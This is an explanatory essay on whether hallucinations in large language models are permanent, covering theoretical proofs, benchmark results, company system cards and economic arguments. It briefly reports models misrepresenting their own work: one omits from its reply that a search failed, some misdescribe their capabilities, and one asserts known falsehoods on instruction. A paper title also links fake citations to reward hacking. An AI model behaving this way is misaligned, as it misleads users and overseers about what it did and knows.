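# Will Lockett on AI hallucinations and the unreliability of large language models

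## What does Will Lockett claim about errors in language models?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train them on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer requests. Their answers are fluent and often right, but a model can give a false answer in the same confident tone, citing a court case that never took place or a book that nobody wrote. People usually call this hallucination, and since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 they have argued over whether the problem is temporary or permanent.

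Will Lockett, a freelance writer in the UK who covers technology, climate and politics, is pessimistic about errors in language models. Reletter's directory entry for Lockett's Substack newsletter, *Planet Earth & Beyond*, includes the self-description "Climate & Politics Journalist". The position attributed to Lockett is that false output is part of how language models work, that engineers will not get rid of it, and that it undermines the business that companies have built on the models. This is a summary that does not draw on the text of any of Lockett's posts. The only direct evidence is three post titles, which contain no reasoning, studies or dated predictions.

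### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. This goes on until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with each token's probability depending on everything before it:

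P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. The training text names Paris as the capital of France far more often than Lyon, so the true continuation is also the likely one. With an obscure fact, such as the year a little-known person finished a degree, the probability may be spread over several plausible years, and the software still picks one. If it picks the wrong year, it generates the rest of the answer from text that includes that year.

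Right and wrong answers thus come out of the same process, which Furze (2026) treats as the central point in *What are AI hallucinations?* Furze thinks "bullshitting" is a better word than "hallucinating", because the usual term suggests a fault of perception that real sources would cure. This argument has some merit, but a single process can produce truth and falsehood in any proportion, and giving the model real sources does change the probabilities. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, accepts that web search and internal filters can improve accuracy, but holds that hallucinations persist because the model is predicting likely words.

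### Hallucinations, abstentions and reasoning mistakes

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as cases where a model confidently gives an answer that isn't true. In the research paper of the same name, Kalai, Vempala and colleagues (2025) asked three models about Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, gave a title about boosting and online algorithms and placed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek's model gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. These answers cannot all be true, but a reader who saw only one of them would have had little reason to doubt it.

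An abstention is a reply that gives no specific answer, such as "I don't know". An abstention from any of those three models would have been unhelpful but not false. A model generates "I don't know" token by token, in the same loop as any other reply, and training can make it more or less likely. Someone who counts every unanswered question as a failure can describe the same model quite differently from someone who counts only false answers.

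A reasoning mistake is different from an invented fact. Suppose a model reads that a £40 coat is 15% off and gives the new price as £36, when it should be £34. The model hasn't invented any fact about the coat, so redoing the sum would help but looking up the coat would not. Some sources don't distinguish the two problems. Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.1*, a course page, also uses "hallucinate" for wrong arithmetic, and Kalai and colleagues sort all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, with no separate class for bad reasoning. A complaint that language models "make errors" could therefore be about either problem, and a remedy for one may do little for the other.

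### Three claims that are easy to run together

Lockett makes at least three claims: that errors can never reach zero, that they will not fall far enough to matter, and that the business therefore fails. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

Lockett's claim that errors never reach zero is probably the easiest of his claims to defend, but it is also the weakest objection to using language models. People fly even though no airline can promise that it will never have a crash. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that some researchers think hallucinations will never be fully fixed. It also reports that AI companies are putting speed and scale ahead of measures that would limit the problem. Both can be true, since errors can be impossible to eliminate and still be far more frequent than they need to be.

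How low the error rate needs to be depends on the use. If a document contains 100 factual statements, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole document has only about a 37% chance of being free of error. At 99.9% per statement, that chance rises to about 90%. The difference hardly matters for a list of holiday ideas, but even at the higher rate, about one in ten legal briefs of this length would contain something false unless somebody checked it. So anyone who claims that errors will stay too high needs to give an acceptable error rate as well as a trend. Otherwise, it is hard to see what would count against the claim.

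The failure to fix hallucinations so far does not settle whether anyone will. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, says nobody knows whether the current approach will be enough. A fix would be very profitable and many people are looking for one, so they may find it before long. But the problem has already lasted some years, which could mean it is unusually stubborn.

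The business claim needs further support, because it has to show how errors lead to business failure. A company can sell output that is sometimes wrong if customers can easily check it or if the mistakes do them little harm. It can also lose money on a model that is nearly always right, if running the model costs more than customers will pay. The economist Servaas Storm tries to make the full argument in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025). He argues that failure is inherent in the way language models are built, that larger models bring rapidly diminishing returns, and that a speculative bubble is about to burst as a result. This is close to the position attributed to Lockett, but it doesn't show that Lockett reasons the same way.

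### Which of them does Lockett make?

Lockett's title "AI Has Officially Hit A Dead End" comes closest to an answer. It is about AI in general and does not mention errors, but if progress has stopped, errors presumably stop falling too, which would fit the claim that they will not fall far enough. Brena cites the title in an undated post, *AI Isn’t ‘Hitting A Wall.” Here Is Why*, and contrasts it with another writer's verdict that OpenAI's o3 model was "beyond human". Brena then turns to the arguments of a different pessimist, Jano le Roux, so the post is not a rebuttal of Lockett.

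Reletter lists the other two titles without exact dates, but they appear beside a post on the COP29 climate conference, which suggests they date from late 2024. "AI Leaders Are Getting Utterly Desperate" suggests that the business is in trouble but does not specify how. "I'm Now Terrified of AI, And You Should Be Too" is harder to interpret, since Lockett could be terrified because AI works badly or because it works well. On this evidence, Lockett thought that AI had stalled and that its leaders were under strain. The titles do not show that any of the three claims is Lockett's own, and they do not address whether errors could ever reach zero.

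## Do errors follow from how language models work?

Some errors do follow from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The fullest account is OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the source of the three invented dissertation titles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper's proof covers base models, which have had only this first stage of training. The products people use have had much more, so the proof does not settle the claim attributed to Lockett that errors can never reach zero.

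### Why base models make things up

The proof starts from a task that is easier than writing: judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to pass a statement as valid when the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

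generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures poor calibration. It compares how often the model generates statements above the threshold with how often such statements occur in the source text.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test, in which each possible error accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the items. If the model passes an error as valid, its probability of generating that error is above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's share of the test. The two corrections account for valid statements that the model rejects. A model with a small δ puts about as much probability below the threshold as the source text does. When errors far outnumber valid statements, the valid ones can take up only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to errors.

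Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a base model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and its classification error is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. Doubling the classification error and subtracting 1/364 gives a generation error of at least 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

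The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains many, so real base models probably do worse. The theorem also requires δ to be small, which OpenAI's paper gives a reason to expect. If δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would tend to find that improvement. A model that matched its source perfectly would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of text.

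The proof doesn't depend on models generating one token at a time. According to the paper, people also produce one word at a time. The errors come from fitting a model to a limited sample of language, so a different architecture with the same aim would have the same problem.

### How many facts does this affect?

A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no such pattern, the paper links the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text.

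Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The singleton rate is then 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of one-off items in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By that estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model would get nearly all of those wrong, so it should be wrong on roughly 20% of birthday questions. The model could have memorised the one-off birthdays themselves, but their share is still an estimate of how often it will be asked about birthdays missing from the text.

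The formal guarantee is weaker than this round figure because it subtracts a term for sampling error. Even for a perfectly calibrated model with a 20% singleton rate, it is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues say that Miao and Kearns's follow-up paper, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), largely corroborates the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

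The theory fits some familiar errors better than others. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and capitals appear often in the training text. But models are notorious for inventing academic references, even though most publications are also mentioned in several places and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it is a different explanation, and the singleton theorem does not quantify it.

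Poor representation also explains some mistakes that better models no longer make. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

### Why does guessing survive later training?

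After the first stage, companies train a base model to be a useful assistant, and Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces hallucination. They argue that it doesn't reduce it further because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so a model does better on average by guessing, however unsure it is.

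"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. Nine give no credit for declining to answer. The exception, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect

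p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. At 80% confidence an answer is worth 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it costs 0.6. In general, a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), so a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

The *Nature* version tests the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy (from 49% to 36% for Grok 4), so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the technique improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero.

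The same experiment suggests that better scoring will not be enough. Without the double-checking, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake is of limited use if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

The evidence for the incentive explanation is also incomplete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but do not separate them by experiment. The benchmark review shows that the incentive exists, but not how many of the remaining hallucinations would disappear if developers changed their tests.

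### Could a finished model abstain instead?

OpenAI's paper includes the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", which is hard to reconcile with reading the paper as proof that hallucinations are permanent. Its counterexample is a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows this because the system's output no longer resembles the text it learned from, so δ is large. A base model that assigns a date a 30% probability will generate that date about 30% of the time, but a company can train the finished model to abstain in such cases.

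The counterexample proves that a model can avoid hallucinations, but not that it can do so and still be useful. OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine. Abstaining also means losing some good answers. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) analyses a system with limited memory that has to tell facts from non-facts. It finds that no worthwhile setting is free of hallucination, and that accepting fewer falsehoods means rejecting more truths.

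*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model can't hold back instead of guessing, because it only computes the next token and never chooses whether to answer. On this view, incentives can change the style of what a model generates but not the need to generate something. The description is accurate, but it doesn't follow that a model can't hold back, because training can make "I don't know" a more likely output. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models with a moderate reward for abstaining, and found that wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

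Research on the inside of a model also counts against the objection. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined computations within Claude. It found circuits that lead the model to decline questions by default, as VentureBeat reported. When a question contains a name that the model recognises, other features suppress those circuits and the model answers. It can then invent an answer if it has little information about the person. For example, it might confidently list made-up titles for a minor novelist whose name it recognises, but decline a question about someone whose name is completely unknown to it.

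So at least one model has internal machinery for abstaining, and some of its hallucinations happen when that machinery fails. This is more hopeful than if the model had no trace of the difference between known and unknown, because engineers can try to repair the machinery. But the finding covers only particular circuits and doesn't show what share of hallucinations they cause. Later work has looked for other internal signs of error. *HalluSAE* (2026) detects hallucinations using only 100 internal features, some of which correspond to recognisable faults such as confusing two entities or shifting a number. Detecting an error would let a product withhold the answer but wouldn't supply the right one.

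### Is there a proof that covers every model?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set out to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training. They use a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor made famous. They list every model in every state of training, and every possible question. They then define the "correct" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

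The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' answers. It shows that no model can learn every function a computer could compute. It does not show that a model must get birthdays or court cases wrong, and Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that it does not cover errors on problems within a model's computing ability. They also exempt models that never answer questions outside their training data and models that get help from a database or a search engine. Many current products use such tools.

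A model can also fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely be wrong. For example, it might fail only on questions more than a million words long, which almost nobody asks. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be as close to zero as one likes, even though the set of failures stays infinite. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm. Because the theorem does not establish that any company has enough data, it does not predict low error rates, but it does mean that the diagonal argument is not a reason to expect high ones.

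### Do small errors add up over a long task?

Another argument for pessimism is that longer outputs are more likely to contain an error. As with the document of 100 factual statements, 100 independent steps that are each 99% reliable have about a 37% chance of all being right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, who applied it to individual tokens. But models routinely produce many coherent pages, which would be nearly impossible if the argument held for tokens.

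*Beyond Exponential Decay* replies that the risk is concentrated in a few key tokens, while grammar and context make most of the others nearly certain. If every token in a 1,000-token text has a 1% error rate, the chance of a flawless text is about 0.004%. If only ten tokens carry that risk and the rest are practically safe, the chance is about 90%.

Models can also correct mistakes. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, makes an error at 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them before they do damage. The rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 37% to about 90%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) builds a mathematical model of this kind and finds that success on long tasks depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors.

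But agents have often been bad at this. The same paper cites 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often could not recover after the first one. This may be partly because harder tasks make both mistakes and failed recoveries more likely. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures of different lengths and found that accuracy differed by about 43% between 5-step and 95-step procedures. Models that gave a wrong first answer almost never went on to give the right one.

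These results show that long tasks are harder, but they don't support the simple formula. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when the tasks were separate, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed when they had to do both for two items in a single turn. Multiplying their success rates on the separate tasks would predict near-perfect results. With reasoning, all the models handled the two items, and larger models kept going for longer.

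## Have error rates fallen as the AI companies say?

Error rates have fallen a long way on several tests, but fewer errors do not always mean that a model knows more. In September 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

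The newer model gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, but its accuracy was slightly lower. It made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half the questions, while o4-mini answered almost all of them.

A user of the newer model is much less likely to get a false answer, and loses very few right ones. But when the newer model did answer, it was still wrong more often than right (26 times out of 48). I think optimism about false output is justified, since engineers cut it substantially, but a model that abstains on half the questions is of limited use to someone who needs the answers.

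### Was the improvement steady?

In May 2025, error rates seemed to be rising. Mashable reported that month that hallucinations were getting worse by the AI companies' own measures, with some models hallucinating more than 40% of the time. The model o4-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, had come out a month earlier. People who predicted then that errors would keep growing had data to support their prediction.

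In OpenAI's later figures, error rates rose before they fell. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports results from an OpenAI system card, a document in which an AI company describes how it tested a model. OpenAI used thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the replies.

| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major error |
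|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was therefore worse than GPT-5, the model it replaced. The 40% in Aigazine's title is roughly the improvement over GPT-5.1. Compared with GPT-5, the share of answers with a major error fell by only about a fifth.

Google reported a clearer improvement that year. On FACTS, its own set of factuality tests, Google DeepMind (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions that involve web search, and 35% lower on questions that models answer from memory. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall, but scored only 68.8%. On another test, SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built that test by cutting SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions, because the original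 had wrong answers in its answer key, repetitive questions and a bias towards certain topics.

### What do the companies report for their 2026 models?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The main factuality test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. It was also less likely to repeat the mistake the user had flagged.

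OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were prone to hallucination. That choice may also exaggerate Astra's advantage over Sol. If some of the flagged mistakes were Sol's own, the test consisted partly of Sol's past failures, and almost any other model would look better by comparison.

A simpler test in the same card avoids that problem. OpenAI gave the models a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final reply omitted this fact. With maximum reasoning, Sol omitted it ten times as often as Astra. A reply that leaves out a failed search looks better supported to users than it is.

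OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. These scores probably measure how often the models make misleading claims about their own capabilities, rather than how often they make false statements about the world. The announcement also describes a test of such claims and reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe what it can do, which is almost exactly the ratio between the two scores.

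The number also changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that OpenAI first gave Astra's rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, then as 4.2% again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact set-up. A few points is a small variation for a score of 70%, but a very large one for a score of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. I would put little weight on this benchmark, whichever figure is right.

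Anthropic recently found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer without looking anything up. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, notes on the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the Preview model got 60.1% of a hard question set right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong.

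Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false, if it is instructed to and judges the harm to be low. This isn't hallucination, since the model has the right information, but the user still gets a false statement.

Google has published less. In May 2026 Mashable reported that the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash did not mention hallucinations. When Mashable asked why, a Google spokesperson talked about measuring helpfulness, tone and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), but gave no hallucination rate.

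### What do independent tests show?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience* that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. The original version had 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and the models under test answer from memory. The overall score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and abstentions leave it unchanged. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to give a right answer.

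The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This formula doesn't count right answers. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 9 wrong, and abstains on 1. Its hallucination rate is 90%. Another model gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong, and abstains on 81, so its rate is only 10%, even though it gave the same number of false answers. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right answer, so it can be very high for a model that is seldom wrong.

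Google and OpenAI reduced errors in different ways. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more knowledge, whereas OpenAI got gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain from answering. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was still 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a company can reduce hallucinations and improve accuracy at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Because Astra also answered more questions correctly, its wrong answers as a share of all questions must have fallen by at least 44%. This is better evidence than the SimpleQA comparison, because Astra gave fewer false answers without losing accuracy, and OpenAI did not run the test.

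Google's improvement over about a year looks even larger. Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56%, which, with the 88% hallucination rate, means it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which gives results for the current version of the test, lists Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest overall score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

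The two versions of the test contain different questions, so 39% and 5% are not strictly comparable. But Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version, and the change should have made Carbon's record look worse. Companies also do not seem to have trained their models on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions and the ones Artificial Analysis keeps private differed by only 0.2 points on average.

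These improvements are hard to reconcile with the view that engineers cannot do much about errors, or with a dead end in late 2024, the apparent date of Lockett's title, since they all came later.

Other results from the same test give the pessimist more support. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its overall score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22% of questions. This error rate fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 had become more likely to answer, since OpenAI describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards. The model that gives the most correct answers is therefore far from the most reliable, and someone who picks a model on that basis may also get more false answers than from a model with fewer correct ones.

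A model can also have a very low hallucination rate but know little. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the current results, 4%, but its overall score is not among the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. In September 2026, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which is very small. At any given time, there seems to be a trade-off between avoiding false answers and giving right ones, as the theoretical work on limited memory suggests. Astra's results show that the trade-off can improve from one model to the next.

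### How much does searching the web help?

Many products let the model search before it answers. The AI company Oumi tested the summaries that Google shows above its search results, using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA. According to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

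Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, which gives a rough idea of how such a model does from memory. The 19-point gap is probably a sign that search helps a good deal with questions of this kind. It does not show exactly how much, because the questions were different and Google's summaries may not have used the same version of Gemini 3.

Google rejected Oumi's results, saying that SimpleQA contains wrong target answers and that Oumi used an AI model to grade the summaries. Haas and colleagues also found wrong answers in SimpleQA, which supports the first objection. When the target answer is wrong, a grader will usually mark a correct summary as an error, so the true accuracy could be somewhat above 91%. The same wrong answers would have affected both rounds, though, so the improvement between them is more trustworthy than either score.

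Retrieval can give a model facts it lacks, but the model may still distort a good source when summarising it. Voronoi cites tests by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. Such errors seem much more common with news than with one-line factual questions.

### Why are the published rates so different?

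The published figures run from below 1% to above 90%. At the low end, The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports a result from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which checks whether a model adds unsupported statements when it summarises a document. These rates measure quite different things:

| Rate | Model or product | What the rate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
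| 0.7% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Summaries of a supplied document that add unsupported content | The Day After AI |
| 0.8% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | False claims in replies to typical ChatGPT prompts | Aigazine |
| 5.8% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Replies to those prompts with at least one major error | Aigazine |
| 26% | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Wrong answers among all SimpleQA questions | OpenAI |
| 45% | Several AI assistants | Replies that misrepresent news content | Voronoi |
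| 51% | GPT-6 Astra | Wrong answers among the questions it did not get right | Artificial Analysis |

The two GPT-5.2 figures come from the same test. If a reply contains seven claims and each independently has a 0.8% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is about 5.5%. Companies and critics can therefore choose the figure that supports their argument, because counting false claims gives a lower rate than counting replies that contain one.

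The choice of questions matters even more. A test made of questions that models usually get right can't distinguish between good models, so test designers look for questions that models get wrong. This is sensible for comparing models, but it means the error rate partly reflects how hard the designers tried to find such questions. They also replace questions as models improve, so a benchmark can keep showing many errors while errors in ordinary use become rarer.

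Grading mistakes matter more as models get better. If 3% of the answers in an answer key are wrong, a perfect model will seem to make errors 3% of the time. That hardly affects a comparison between error rates of 75% and 26%, but it could account for most of the difference between 4% and 1%.

The 5.8% figure is probably the most relevant in the table for everyday use, because the prompts resemble real conversations and the rate is per reply. At that rate, someone who asks 20 questions a day would get about one reply a day with a major error.

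## Do the remaining errors make the products unprofitable?

OpenAI measured major errors in about one in 17 of GPT-5.2's replies, and a user who can't tell which replies are wrong has to check them all. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the model saves no time and customers have little reason to pay for it. This is the simplest argument from unreliable output to the commercial conclusion attributed to Lockett.

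Storm, the economist who expects the AI bubble to burst, develops this argument furthest. In 2025 he called the models' errors "incorrectable" because training rewards guessing. He took the point about guessing from OpenAI's researchers, but they had proposed a correction. He also exempted some specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm (2026) adds that companies have to supervise and correct AI output, and that this work cancels much of the gain. He cites a study by the software company Workday, in which rework used up nearly 40% of the time AI saved. Even so, someone who saves five hours a week and loses two to rework still gains three.

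For the economy as a whole, Storm relies on an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu multiplies the share of GDP in tasks that AI could take over within ten years (4.6%), labour's share of the income from those tasks (57%) and the net cost saving (27%):

0.046 × 0.57 × 0.27 ≈ 0.007

That is a productivity gain of 0.7% over the whole decade. Storm thinks the 27% saving may be too high, because using AI has costs that the estimate leaves out. If rework used up 40% of the saving, the gain would fall to about 0.4%. But errors do less to keep the figure small than Acemoglu's assumption that AI takes over few tasks. Even if AI did those tasks for free, the gain would be only 2.6%. The assumption may partly reflect unreliable output, but the calculation doesn't show how much.

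### What does an error cost?

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A task takes 60 minutes by hand. With a model, it takes 15 minutes to generate the work and review it, and there is a 10% chance that the reviewer finds a fault that takes 60 minutes to repair. The expected time is

15 + 0.10 × 60 = 21 minutes

The model saves 39 minutes on average, even though one output in ten needs a complete repair. Now add a 1% chance that the reviewer misses an error, which later costs 4,000 minutes (about 67 hours) to put right:

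21 + 0.01 × 4,000 = 61 minutes

The remaining errors eliminate the gain. Errors that the reviewer catches take up an average of 6 minutes per task, and the much rarer ones that the reviewer misses take up 40. A model's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is profitable.

The example also assumes that people working by hand never make a serious mistake. If they made one in every 200 tasks, the work would take 80 minutes by hand, and the model would again be faster. So the model should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work. Storm gives one such comparison from CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software. CodeRabbit found 70% more problems in AI-generated code than in code that people wrote.

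A company could try to prevent serious errors by training its model to abstain more often. Wei Xing argues that frequent abstention would drive users away. That is plausible for casual questions, where a wrong answer does little harm and "I don't know" is annoying, but less convincing for the task in the example. If the model abstained on one task in five, leaving the user to do it by hand, and this removed all the unnoticed errors, the average would be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 21, or about 29 minutes, which is less than half of 61. Users would also see fewer abstentions than models produce on tests, because test designers choose hard questions.

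### Did AI slow programmers down?

The best-known evidence against a saving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

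Unreliable output probably caused part of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. But that time doesn't account for the whole slowdown. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, and reviewing and cleanup would take only about 11 of the 119 minutes. Some of the remaining extra time may have been spent prompting for suggestions that the programmers then rejected. Becker and colleagues also point to the size of the projects and the programmers' familiarity with them. They warn that AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

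METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first one.

| Experiment | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

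Both of the later intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no speedup, but they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part for the same reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's concern, since programmers were most likely to hold back those tasks.

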